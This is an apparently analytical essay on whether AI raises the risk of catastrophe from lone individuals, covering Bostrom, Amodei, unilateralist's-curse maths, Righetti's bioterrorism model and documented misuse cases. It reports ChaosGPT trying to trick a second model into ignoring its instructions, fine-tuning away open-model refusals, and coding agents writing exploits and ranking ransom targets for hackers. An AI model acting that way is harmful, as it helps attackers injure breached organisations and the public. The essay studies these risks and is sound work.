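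The criminologist Paul Gill and colleagues reported a higher figure in 2014. Among 119 people who had committed or planned lone-actor terrorism, others knew specific details of the preparations in 58% of cases. Some of the difference may arise because Gill's sample includes people who never got as far as an attack, and a plotter who talks is easier to stop. In both studies, family and friends provide real but very incomplete protection. AI may weaken it further, because someone who can put technical questions to a model has less reason to ask an acquaintance who might become suspicious.

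### Motives in a large population

These restraints are enough for nearly everyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers what would happen if a technology became so destructive that restraining nearly everyone was not enough. After Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, scientists learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Luckily, these are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had one. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

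In this "easy nukes" story, secrecy fails. Szilard can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics, the students it expels will wonder why, and some will guess correctly. Confiscating all the glass, metal and batteries would mean giving up modern life. Once the method is known, nihilists, extortionists and people who are merely curious to see what happens begin destroying cities.

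The scenario doesn't require many such people. Bostrom assumes only that motives vary widely in any large population, so a person picked at random has some small chance of wanting to do this, whether from hatred, delusion or a grudge. Among billions of people, some will want to. He calls those who would act in ways that destroy civilisation, even if they lost a great deal by it, the "apocalyptic residual", and thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million. None of them would have to destroy civilisation alone, since a few hundred people who each destroyed one city would be enough.

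Lawsuits, lost business and prison all deter harm by threatening whoever causes it with a personal loss, but people in the apocalyptic residual are by definition willing to accept a large one. Bostrom therefore concludes that for a sufficiently destructive technology, deterrence would be inadequate even if the police were certain to catch every attacker.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would cut this kind of risk by only 5–10%, because nobody knows how destructive the next technology will be. He treats it as about equally likely that the technology would let an average person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, a range of roughly four powers of ten. Halving the number of attackers prevents a catastrophe only if the full number would have caused one and half would not. A factor of two is 0.3 of a power of ten, so this is the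 case across only about 0.3/4, or 7.5%, of the range.

There is some evidence that these incentives fail to restrain some people. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, writes that the wish to end the world is more common than most people would assume, but that those who have it are often mentally ill and not very competent. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was more capable than most. By the mid-1990s it had recruited more than 10,000 people, including some with scientific training. Its leaders had predicted an apocalypse, and after the cult failed to win power in the 1990 elections, they began trying to cause one and set up programmes to make chemical and biological weapons. Most members did not know about this. The cult's attacks killed dozens of people, far fewer than its leaders had hoped.

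Aum had money, land and years to work in, and it still fell well short, which suggests that mass destruction was hard in the 1990s. The easy-nukes argument shows that a wide range of motives would be disastrous if mass destruction were easy, but it doesn't show that mass destruction will become easy, and Bostrom regards that as an open question. How easy it would have to be to threaten civilisation depends on how much damage a single success can do. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, but Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years if the same effort could produce a pathogen capable of killing billions.

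### Ability without the motive, and motive without the ability

The worst attacks currently require a lot of skill, which protects the public because most people who want to commit them have little. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that people with the ability to carry out such attacks may even tend to be less likely to want to. A person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a stable, disciplined personality, and so, like a firm, has a great deal to lose. A disturbed loner has less to lose and might carry out a school shooting, but probably could not make a biological weapon.

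Some highly trained people have still carried out attacks. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who sent bombs through the post, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. Amodei considers such people rare but hard to catch, because the abilities that make them dangerous also help them hide. Seiichi Endo, a member of the cult Aum Shinrikyo, tried to produce anthrax and Ebola for the group but failed despite his training in virology.

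Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against Amodei's claim. He answers that we should expect this if attacks are difficult. Suppose 1,000 people want to commit a certain kind of attack but only 20 have the skill. All the successful attackers will come from those 20, so anyone who studies them will find that they are skilled, even though few of the people who wanted to attack were. If an AI system then supplies the skill, the other 980 become dangerous too.

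Amodei expects AI to give a loner the ability of a virologist without the career, temperament or training that now usually come with it. He worries less about a model that recites facts than about one that guides an average person through a long process and helps whenever something goes wrong, as technical support does for someone who can't fix their own computer.

Amodei supports the negative correlation between ability and motive with a plausible portrait and a handful of cases, which is thin evidence. But his argument doesn't depend on the correlation. Even if ability and motive were unrelated, removing the need for skill would greatly increase the number of people who have both. A negative correlation makes the risk greater, because the people who gain the ability are then more likely to misuse it than those who already had it.

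Amodei thinks the best objection is that most disturbed people may lack the patience for a biological attack, which might take months of work even with an AI system's help. They may also find the idea unattractive, because the attacker could well catch the disease, the disease is hard to aim at particular people, and such an attack doesn't suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. Violent people also tend to copy one another. Amodei notes that serial killings were common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became more common later, although no new technology explains the change.

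Amodei nevertheless calls this "very flimsy protection". The kinds of violence people commit can change for no obvious reason, and one person can start a new trend. Ideological terrorists can be extremely patient, as the September 11 hijackers were. Advances in biology might also allow diseases that target people of a particular ancestry, which would give some people a new motive. He thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as one becomes widely possible, but that the risk becomes serious when added up over millions of people and several years.

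The patience objection is strongest where a person has to do the work by hand. Someone growing a pathogen must work in the lab day after day, however good the AI's advice is. If an attack takes place entirely on computers, an AI agent can do the tedious part overnight, and its user needs only enough patience to start it and come back. So attackers' impatience probably protects the public better against biological attacks than against hacking.

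### When one well-meaning person is enough

People can also do great damage with good intentions. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits, reportedly saying that they could do little harm and would provide some hunting. Many others could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to illustrate a general problem. Suppose several people could each take some action alone, and all of them want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Some will guess too high and some too low. One positive estimate is enough for the action to happen, so the most optimistic person decides for everyone. The more people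 there are, the further that person's estimate is likely to be above the true value.

In the simplest model, an action has a true value *V*, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each person sees *V* plus a random error. If *p* is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful action for a good one, and *N* people judge independently, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

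Bostrom and colleagues work through a case in which the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. The table gives results for that case and, using the same formula, for an action three times as harmful.

| People able to act | Chance that someone acts, *V* = −1 | Chance that someone acts, *V* = −3 |
|---|---|---|
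| 1 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 4 | about 50% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 97% | 3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 74% |

A small group will almost always avoid the clearly terrible idea in the last column, but among a thousand equally sensible people, at least one will probably act on it. The model assumes that people make mistakes independently. Hobbyists who read the same forums will tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may behave more like a few dozen independent judges. But when they are wrong, many of them may act at once.

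A thoughtful person can correct for the problem by reasoning that if they are the only one to act, everyone else must have judged the idea to be bad, and then demanding stronger evidence before going ahead. In one version of the model, a person should act only if their estimate is above 0.54 when two people could act, and above 1 when four could. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the curse, so it is not a flaw in collective action as such. But they have to know roughly how many others could do the same thing, and care enough to make the correction. A person working alone at home has to make all of it themselves, whereas colleagues in a firm supply some of it whether or not the enthusiast wants it.

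Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position defer to the group, for example by obeying existing laws, holding a vote or imagining how a vote would go. They admit, however, that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most others with access would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that history gives little support to a general rule against acting alone.

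Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may simply be more memorable than failed ones, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from a little recklessness. The objection is still a fair one against applying the rule to everything, but it is much weaker where the possible harm is very large and irreversible. A mistaken leak can embarrass a government, and the country can recover, but Australia has never managed to eradicate the rabbits introduced there.

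One way AI hobbyists can act alone is by removing a model's limits. A programmer who finds an open-weight model's refusals annoying, or who thinks adults should be free to read what they like, might strip them out and post the result for others to download. Hundreds of people may have considered doing this and decided against it, but it takes only one to make the altered model available. The staff of the *Progressive*, an American magazine, made a similar choice in the late 1970s when they worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published it. They believed that nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War, and they accepted that the article might help more countries to build the bomb.

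The other way is to give a capable agent an open-ended goal. In April 2023 somebody did this with Auto-GPT, a free program that let a language model plan tasks, search the web and hand work to other models. The user called the agent ChaosGPT, told it to "destroy humanity", "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality", and set it to run continuously. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reports that ChaosGPT searched for the most destructive weapons and found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb. It then prompted a second model for help. When the reply stated a focus on peace, ChaosGPT tried to trick the second model into ignoring its instructions. This failed, and ChaosGPT went back to searching the web. It also posted two tweets from an account with 19 followers, and had no other effect on the world.

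The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* presented the episode as an example of the unilateralist's curse, since it would take only one person to ask a dangerous system to do harm. The fit is imperfect because the curse concerns people who misjudge what is good for everyone, and this user may have been joking or may have correctly judged that the agent was too weak to hurt anybody. But the experiment was harmless because the 2023 agent was weak, and agents have improved enormously since. The episode is better evidence about how users behave. Within weeks of getting a free autonomous agent, someone gave it the worst goal they could think of, apparently to see what it would do.

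### The firm between the individual and the model

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that incentives fail to restrain some users of every popular product. He tells a story about a military aircraft with identical levers for the flaps and landing gear, placed side by side. Pilots kept raising the wheels as they came in to land, even though their own safety was at stake. The accidents ended only when someone fixed a small rubber wheel to one of the levers. Wentworth argues that any product with enough users will have some who are tired, distracted or foolish, whatever the penalty for mistakes. He applies the same reasoning to deliberate misuse, and considers it practically certain that some people will use any widely available product to do harm.

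Wentworth concludes that manufacturers should usually pay for the harm, because only they can reduce misuse across all their users. Critics reply that designing against malice costs more and achieves less than designing against carelessness. A tired pilot doesn't look for a way round the rubber wheel, but a criminal will study a safeguard and keep trying until it fails. The critics add that insurers generally won't cover damage a customer causes on purpose, and that Wentworth's rule would have made Boeing liable for the September 11 attacks. These are good reasons to doubt that manufacturers should always pay, but they don't undermine Wentworth's claim about users, which implies that punishing users after the event can never be enough on its own.

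Wentworth proposes that the seller of a product like a gun should know its customers and cover the harm they are too poor to pay for. Sellers of AI can do the first part because most individuals get their AI from a company, which can ask who they are, refuse some requests and close their accounts. How much individuals' motives matter therefore depends heavily on how much the company stands to lose if it serves the wrong person. Small providers have the least to lose, and the law may not make up for this. Amodei points out that two state AI safety laws, SB 53 and RAISE, exempt companies with annual revenue under $500 million.

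A developer no longer has an incentive to screen customers once it gives the weights away. It may still fear blame for the release, and may test the model thoroughly beforehand. But it has to decide once for everyone who might ever download the model, before any of them has done anything suspicious, and it cannot cut off those who later do. Users can also cheaply train away the model's refusals. According to Nielsen, the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an existing open model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent.

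## How much does the risk grow as more individuals become capable?

Suppose a million people can use a system powerful enough to help them cause a disaster, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing one in any given year. No single person in this group is worth worrying about, but the group as a whole is. The formula for the unilateralist's curse also gives the chance that at least one of *N* people causes a disaster in a year, with *q* now standing for each person's chance of doing so through malice, carelessness or honest misjudgement:

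*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

With these numbers *P* is about 9.5%, and over ten years the chance is 63%.

While *P* is small, it rises almost in proportion to *N*. A thousand such people would together have only a 0.01% chance of causing a disaster in a year. In an interview quoted in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher Toby Ord warned that as biotechnology spreads, the pool of people who might include someone bent on worldwide catastrophe could become thousands or millions of times larger.

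The formula again assumes independence, but many people use the same few models, so a new way round one model's safeguards could make many of them more dangerous at once. Suppose each year has a one in ten chance of being a bad year, in which everyone's chance of causing a disaster is ten times higher, and that in other years the chance is zero. The average is still one disaster per decade, but disasters now tend to cluster. The chance of at least one falls to about 6.3% a year and 48% over ten years, while a year with one disaster is more likely to have several.

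A bigger difficulty is that nobody can measure *q* directly. The same million people would cause a disaster about once in a thousand years if *q* were one in a billion, but about ten disasters a year if it were one in 100,000. Narrowing this range requires working out what an attacker must do and how often people who try would succeed.

### The risk chain

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked whether the greater biological threat comes from the many people with few resources or the few organisations with a lot. They treat an attack as a chain of steps, and the attacker has to pass every one. The chance of passing each step rises with the attacker's power along an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for the weakest attackers, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for the strongest. Power follows a power law, so weak actors are far more common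 than strong ones.

If *M* actors try, and each has a chance *s* of passing any one step, the expected number who get through *k* steps is:

expected successes = *M* × *s*^*k*

In an invented example, a million individuals each pass a step with probability 0.1, and 100 organisations each pass it with probability 0.9. For now, we assume that all of them try.

| Case | Successes by individuals | Successes by organisations |
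|---|---|---|
| Six steps | 1 | 53 |
| Three steps | 1,000 | 73 |
| Six steps, with AI raising individuals to 0.3 per step | 729 | 53 |

With six steps, a successful attack almost certainly comes from an organisation, even though individuals outnumber organisations by ten thousand to one. This matches the main result in *Who Should We Fear More*, that the likely culprit is a powerful actor. But weak actors quickly overtake strong ones as the number of steps falls. In the example, individuals have 10 successes to the organisations' 59 with five steps, and 100 to 66 with four.

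The last row shows the same effect without removing any steps. Tripling a person's chance at each of six steps multiplies their overall chance by 3⁶, which is 729. Organisations can't gain nearly as much, because they already pass most steps. Even perfect success at every step would only take them from 53 to 100. Modest help at every step therefore helps a weak attacker far more than a strong one.

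But hardly anyone tries. If one individual in a million and one organisation in a hundred tried, the expected successes in the last row would fall to 0.0007 for individuals and 0.53 for organisations, so organisations would again have far more. Few organisations have wanted such weapons either. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Biology's tectonic shifts and novel risks* cites a count by the biological weapons expert Seth Carus that no more than eight states had biological weapons programmes at any one time between 1915 and 2015.

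Sandberg and Nelson also considered chains whose steps differ in difficulty, and found that the hardest step does most to limit who succeeds. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that biology has one step so hard that it rules out individuals. Anyone who designs a new disease has to find out whether it would spread. Montague reasons that this depends much less on the organism than on the people and surroundings it meets, so nobody can work it out from the design. The developer would have to test it under realistic conditions, and again after every change, which is expensive and hard to hide. More intelligence would not help much, because the developer would still lack data about the world.

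Montague estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones. If only one individual in ten million could pass the sixth step in the invented example, the expected number of successes among a million people would be 0.1, even with an AI system that made the other five steps certain. States could do the testing, but Montague thinks they mostly have easier ways to make war. That leaves small organised groups with a cause, such as Aum Shinrikyo.

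Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, but the two papers are closer than Montague suggests. Sandberg and Nelson found that individuals, taken together, are the main danger only when chains are short, and Montague leaves out that condition. Montague's argument is also limited to new diseases capable of global catastrophe. Someone who used a known disease could skip the testing. Montague accepts this, but replies that defenders would know the disease too and could respond much faster than they did to COVID-19. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but it does not show that an individual could not carry out such an attack.

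### An estimate for lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, replaces the invented numbers with estimates. The work comes from GovAI, a non-profit organisation that researches AI governance, and it concerns known viruses more than new ones. It asks how likely a lone attacker is to cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. A "lone attacker" here can be up to five people, as long as no state or terrorist organisation directs them. The model multiplies six quantities:

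- *A*, the number of people with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment
- *L*, the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory
- *O*, the share of those who would also get past the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, including the police
- *R*, the share who would try in a given year
- *E*, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic
- *D*, the number of deaths if it does

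Righetti's summary tables label *O* as the share of people who are stopped, but in the derivation and the arithmetic it is the share who are not.

Righetti estimates these quantities separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else who could afford to try. The evidence includes past terrorist plots, interviews, and a survey of 46 experts and 22 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Righetti then supposes that a future AI system raises the share of science graduates who could make such a virus by ten percentage points and helps people write attack plans that a panel of judges would rate as satisfactory. The estimates assume that nobody adds new safeguards in response.

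The table gives Righetti's central values, with arrows where the AI system changes them. The last two rows come from multiplying the values above them.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (*A*) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus (*L*) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Get past other obstacles (*O*) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Try each year, per million (*R*) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
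| Attack becomes an epidemic (*E*) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| **Yearly chance of an epidemic** | 0.12% → 0.23% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |
| **Share of the total risk** | 74% → 21% | 20% → 61% | 7% → 18% |

These products add up to an annual risk that rises from 0.16% to 1.13%. Righetti's own figures, 0.15% and 1.05%, differ slightly because they are medians from 100,000 runs of the model, each of which drew every quantity from a range of plausible values.

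Before the AI system arrives, biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk, although they make up fewer than one in a thousand of the people counted. Afterwards, science graduates account for most of the risk and about two-thirds of the increase. PhDs gain less from it because many could already do the work.

Righetti estimates that the number of people able to carry out such an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold. This is because Righetti expects biologists to be more likely to try, since they know the option exists and have a better chance of success. Amodei suspects instead that people with this kind of training are less likely than others to want to carry out an attack.

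This disagreement greatly affects the answer. Suppose the AI system changes what people can do but not how willing they are to try. With Righetti's original values for *R*, the risk rises about fourfold. If all three groups were equally willing, it would rise about ninefold. If Amodei is right, it would rise further, but at most elevenfold, which is how much the ability of science graduates grows.

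The rest of Righetti's sevenfold increase comes from assuming that people outside biology become twice as willing to attempt an attack once it looks more achievable. The effects of ability and willingness multiply. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when Righetti raised only the ability of science graduates, to 10%, and below 33,000 when Righetti raised only their willingness, to one in a million. Raising both took expected deaths above 100,000 a year.

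Righetti also includes patience in *L*, estimating from past plots and the survey that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the project's length doubles. Of those who put in one month, about a third would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. At present, most science graduates who might succeed are among the very few who would keep going for a year or more. An AI system would therefore have to speed the work up a great deal, so that people who give up after three to six months could finish it.

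### How far to trust the numbers

The least certain quantity is *R*, the share of people who try. To estimate it for science graduates, Righetti looked for past attackers who might have chosen an epidemic disease if they had been able to, and there seemed to be about two in 30 years, or roughly one per hundred million people per year. Public attempts to assassinate American presidents have been about eight times as common, relative to population. Righetti chose a figure between these two rates. Over 40 years of adult life, it adds up to about 1.2 people per million, which is close to Bostrom's guess that the apocalyptic residual exceeds one in a million. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because Righetti is counting a different group, anyone who spends a month trying to turn a virus into a weapon.

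Attempts that fail or that the police keep quiet may never enter the public record. Righetti gives the example of ricin, a poison made from castor beans. There have been about eight public cases in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists think more than ten people a year intend to use it. If epidemic plots go unreported to the same degree, *R* is about 30 times too low.

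Experts also disagree about *L*. Some told Righetti that even someone with a biology PhD would struggle outside their own speciality, while others said that most beginners could succeed with what is available online. Trials can measure how well beginners do, but not how many people want to start an epidemic.

The final results have very wide ranges:

| | Before | With the AI system |
|---|---|---|
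| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The brackets contain 90% of the simulated results. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion. If the AI system could also help people find more dangerous viruses, the estimate would rise to 52,000 deaths a year.

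The figure of 14,000 is the median of the simulated results, a few of which are extremely bad. If the results roughly follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for lopsided data, their average is about four times the median, or nearly 60,000 deaths a year. The average is the better guide to how much to spend on prevention because it fully counts the rare, enormous epidemics.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their median estimate for the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and for expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. These figures are close to Righetti's but a little lower. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning before they answered, which probably drew their estimates towards Righetti's. They also disagreed so strongly that in several cases one person's whole range lay outside another's.

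Righetti concludes that an AI system this helpful would justify targeted safeguards but not an extreme reaction. That seems reasonable as long as AI does no more than the model assumes. The sixfold to sevenfold increase is more reliable than the exact risk figures, because an error in *O*, *E* or *D* would usually change both the before and after figures by the same proportion.

### Why have attacks been so rare?

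Righetti cites a review which found that biological attacks by terrorists killed nine people between 1970 and 2019. Five of them died in 2001, when somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators. Pandora Report's *25 Years After 9/11* (2026) puts the number of anthrax cases at 22. The attacker clearly had the skill, but anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so the letters could not start an epidemic.

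Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, as Righetti reports, and turned to sarin, a nerve gas, after several biological agents had failed. This suggests that *L* and *O* were very low for one person in the 1990s.

No one has ever deliberately caused an epidemic of the kind Righetti studies, but that record is only limited evidence of how low the risk is. If the chance had been 0.15% a year, Righetti's estimate before the AI system, the world would have had a 93% chance of getting through 50 years without one. At 1% a year, the estimate after it, the chance would still have been 61%. Fifty years without such an epidemic is therefore enough to rule out a risk above about 6% a year, but not to distinguish between the two estimates.

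Why attacks have been rare matters more than how long they have been rare. If they are rare because they are difficult, AI could remove people's main protection, but better tools will make much less difference if almost nobody wants to carry out an attack. In the model, the effect of AI depends on whether *L* or *R* has kept the number of attacks low.

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* takes the first view. It argues that past attacks were rare and weak mostly because of technical limits, and that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. Specialists at a workshop held by CGSR (2026), a security research centre at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, were less sure. Their summary says the technical barriers seem low and finds "no good explanation" for the near-absence of attacks. It suggests that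 attackers may expect better results from explosives or chemicals, or that the taboo against using disease as a weapon is stronger than people think.

Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* considers the benefits and drawbacks for the attacker. AI researchers tend to ask how a model could help someone build a weapon, whereas people who work in biosecurity look for what currently limits attackers most. If the main limit is that other methods suit attackers better, a model's help with building the weapon may change little.

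Robin Hanson makes a more general complaint in a response to Bostrom, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Hanson notes that people often claim small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs, aircraft or computers, but has "yet to see anyone show a data series" in which this happens for any of these harms. Hanson quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years earlier. The post also quotes Sandberg, who looked for a trend in 2018 and found no strong one. The most lethal weapons had become much more powerful, but they needed large teams to support them.

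This challenges the idea that *L* and *D* have been rising for individuals. Sandberg's observation explains the missing trend. A bigger weapon has usually needed a bigger organisation, which brings back the restraints that come with having colleagues. A disease or self-copying software could break this connection, since the damage it does depends on how far it spreads, and an AI agent could do some of the support team's work. These are reasons to expect a change in the future, but Hanson is right that, on the record up to 2018, the people predicting a rise had not shown one.

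### Lone attackers and organised groups

Some specialists accept that AI increases the danger from biological and chemical weapons but think that the lone attacker gets too much attention. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes an article by Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who developed the risk-chain model with Sandberg. Hersman and Nelson object that AI companies concentrate on one person releasing a pandemic virus and give much less attention to states and terrorist groups. They also want separate safety tests for chemical weapons, explosives and diseases that do not spread. A model that is useless for making a virus might still help with one of these, and such an attack could kill many people.

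Their criticism concerns *A*, because it is about who gets counted. Righetti's table includes only lone attackers who are trying to cause an epidemic. Righetti agrees that this is one narrow route and suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk. Righetti studied lone attackers first because they are the least likely to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to change the outcome. This is a sound reason to study them, but it does not mean they pose the largest risk. An organisation that already has a good chance of success would gain little from AI and could still be more dangerous than all the individuals together.

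The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts distinguish between AI that spreads existing abilities to more people and specialised biological design tools that could extend what sophisticated actors can do. The second effect would increase *D*, because each success could kill more people. The invented example, where organisations could at most double their successes, does not include this effect.

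Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID-19, worries most that a dangerous agent will escape by accident from a deliberate programme (Axios, *A convergence of biological risks*, 2026). Jha has since founded a company that aims to detect new biological threats, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, this scenario does not require anyone willing to start an epidemic, so a very low *R* would not protect against it.

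However, each extra member of an organised group is another person who might reveal the plan. The formula for many small chances also gives the risk that at least one member will do so. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses it to estimate how long a conspiracy could stay secret. If each member has a 1% chance of giving the plan away in any month, a group of 30 has a 26% monthly risk of exposure, compared with 1% for a person working alone. Righetti cites a study of terrorists in the United States, which found that an average of 1,900 days passed between lone attackers' first preparations and their arrest, compared with 370 days for groups. An individual who uses AI in place of accomplices could gain some of a group's abilities while remaining as hard to find as a person working alone.

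Mauroni is more sceptical than Hersman and Nelson, and doubts that states or known terrorist groups have much use for AI-designed diseases either. Mauroni asks whether a disturbed loner with a high-school education could handle dangerous material, deliver it effectively and tell nobody. These are doubts about *L*, *O* and *E*. Mauroni also asks why such a person would not buy a rifle instead, which is a doubt about *R*.

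Righetti's model already accounts for much of this. It assumes that only about one in 100 million people in the least educated group would try in a given year, and that at most 1% of them could make the virus even with AI. Removing that group would lower the risk after uplift from 1.13% to 0.92%. Most of the risk in the model comes from people with scientific training, whom Mauroni's example leaves out. The question about the rifle is harder to answer because it applies to educated attackers too. For nearly anyone who wants to kill a few people, a gun will remain easier to use than a disease, however good AI becomes. The estimate therefore depends on how many attackers a gun would not satisfy, which nobody knows.

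Computer attacks are different because a failed attempt usually has milder consequences for the attacker, so one person can try repeatedly. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* applies the same kind of model to nine types of cyberattack. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm done by a success. Separating attackers from attempts is useful because AI can increase either. If one person's agents make a hundred attempts overnight, they add as much expected harm as a hundred people who each try once, provided that each attempt is equally likely to succeed. The risk from hacking can therefore grow a great deal even if the number of people who want to cause harm stays the same.

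## What have individuals done with capable AI so far?

The best-documented cases of individuals misusing capable AI are computer break-ins, partly because coding agents log their users' requests. These agents are language models that can write programs, run them and act on the results.

### An amateur and a professional

In June 2026, security researchers analysed the logs of one such attacker. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* says the logs came from a friend of the researchers, whose server the intruder was using to attack other people. The friend discovered this and copied the intruder's files before cleaning up. The files held more than 1,000 sessions with coding agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Code and occasionally OpenAI's Codex, and evidence of break-ins at 14 or more companies.

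BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* reports that the intruder was a young man from Ethiopia. The researchers know this because the logs of the agent he used included a request to edit his CV. His instructions were vague and full of typos. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), Claude filled in what he left out, looking for weaknesses in the targets' systems, writing the code to exploit them and collecting the data.

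He had less success making money. He tried to steal about $4 million in cryptocurrency and failed. He also asked Claude what the stolen data might fetch in ransom, and it ranked the companies by likely payment in a report titled "Goldmine". The safeguards rarely hindered him. The logs record only ten policy violations across all the sessions, and BGR mentions only one request that he never got past them, to steal data from the accounts of a particular person and their family.

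AI probably added a lot to what he could do, because Claude wrote all the code and he seems to have understood little of the work himself. But nobody knows what he could have done without AI, since beginners have long been able to download hacking tools and some companies are badly defended.

An earlier case involved a more skilled attacker. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) disclosed that a "sophisticated cybercriminal" had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the hacker attacked them within about a month and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in cryptocurrency, though the victims may have paid much less. Anthropic says it disrupted the operation.

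The agent probably helped this attacker mainly by doing work that a gang would normally share. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, and Anthropic describes how it could also keep track of stolen passwords and refine the extortion strategy. The attacker, a professional, may have been able to do each job alone, but not all of them against 17 organisations in a month.

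The amateur reached nearly as many organisations as the professional. The comparison is rough, because the amateur had newer models, may have had more time and may have chosen easier targets. Still, if hacking required as much skill as it used to, the professional should have reached many more organisations than the amateur did.

Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, has collected many more logs from hackers' computers. Some of the hackers had used AI to write very sophisticated malicious code. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported that Talos found hackers of all skill levels using AI to develop attacks and find software flaws. They mostly used closed models, which run only on the provider's servers.

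### Violent attackers who consulted a chatbot

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people at her home and at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026) reports that eight months earlier OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account linked to her for activity related to violence. The company did not tell the police, because it saw no sign of an imminent attack. The family of a girl gravely injured in the attack is suing OpenAI.

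The case is better evidence about detection than about uplift. A shooting requires little technical knowledge, so a chatbot probably added little to what the killer could do. But because she used one, OpenAI had a warning that a gun shop or library might never have had.

*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, a paper from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 in which somebody used generative AI to help prepare an attack. It leaves out the use of AI for propaganda. One suspect is a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in August 2026 and accuse of planning a school attack, possibly with the help of AI.

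The count shows that plotters now use chatbots, as a large share of the population does, but it is not enough to establish that any of the eleven plots depended on one. If a search engine would also have answered a plotter's question, asking a chatbot saves the plotter a little time but adds no new ability.

The most detailed account of what violent people get from chatbots concerns an organised group, the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes interviews with 27 former members, who said the group had used the leading AI systems since 2023 to handle captured weapons, make bombs more lethal and work out why attacks had failed. A former commander told Juelich that AI provided accuracy, whereas learning by trial and error could be fatal.

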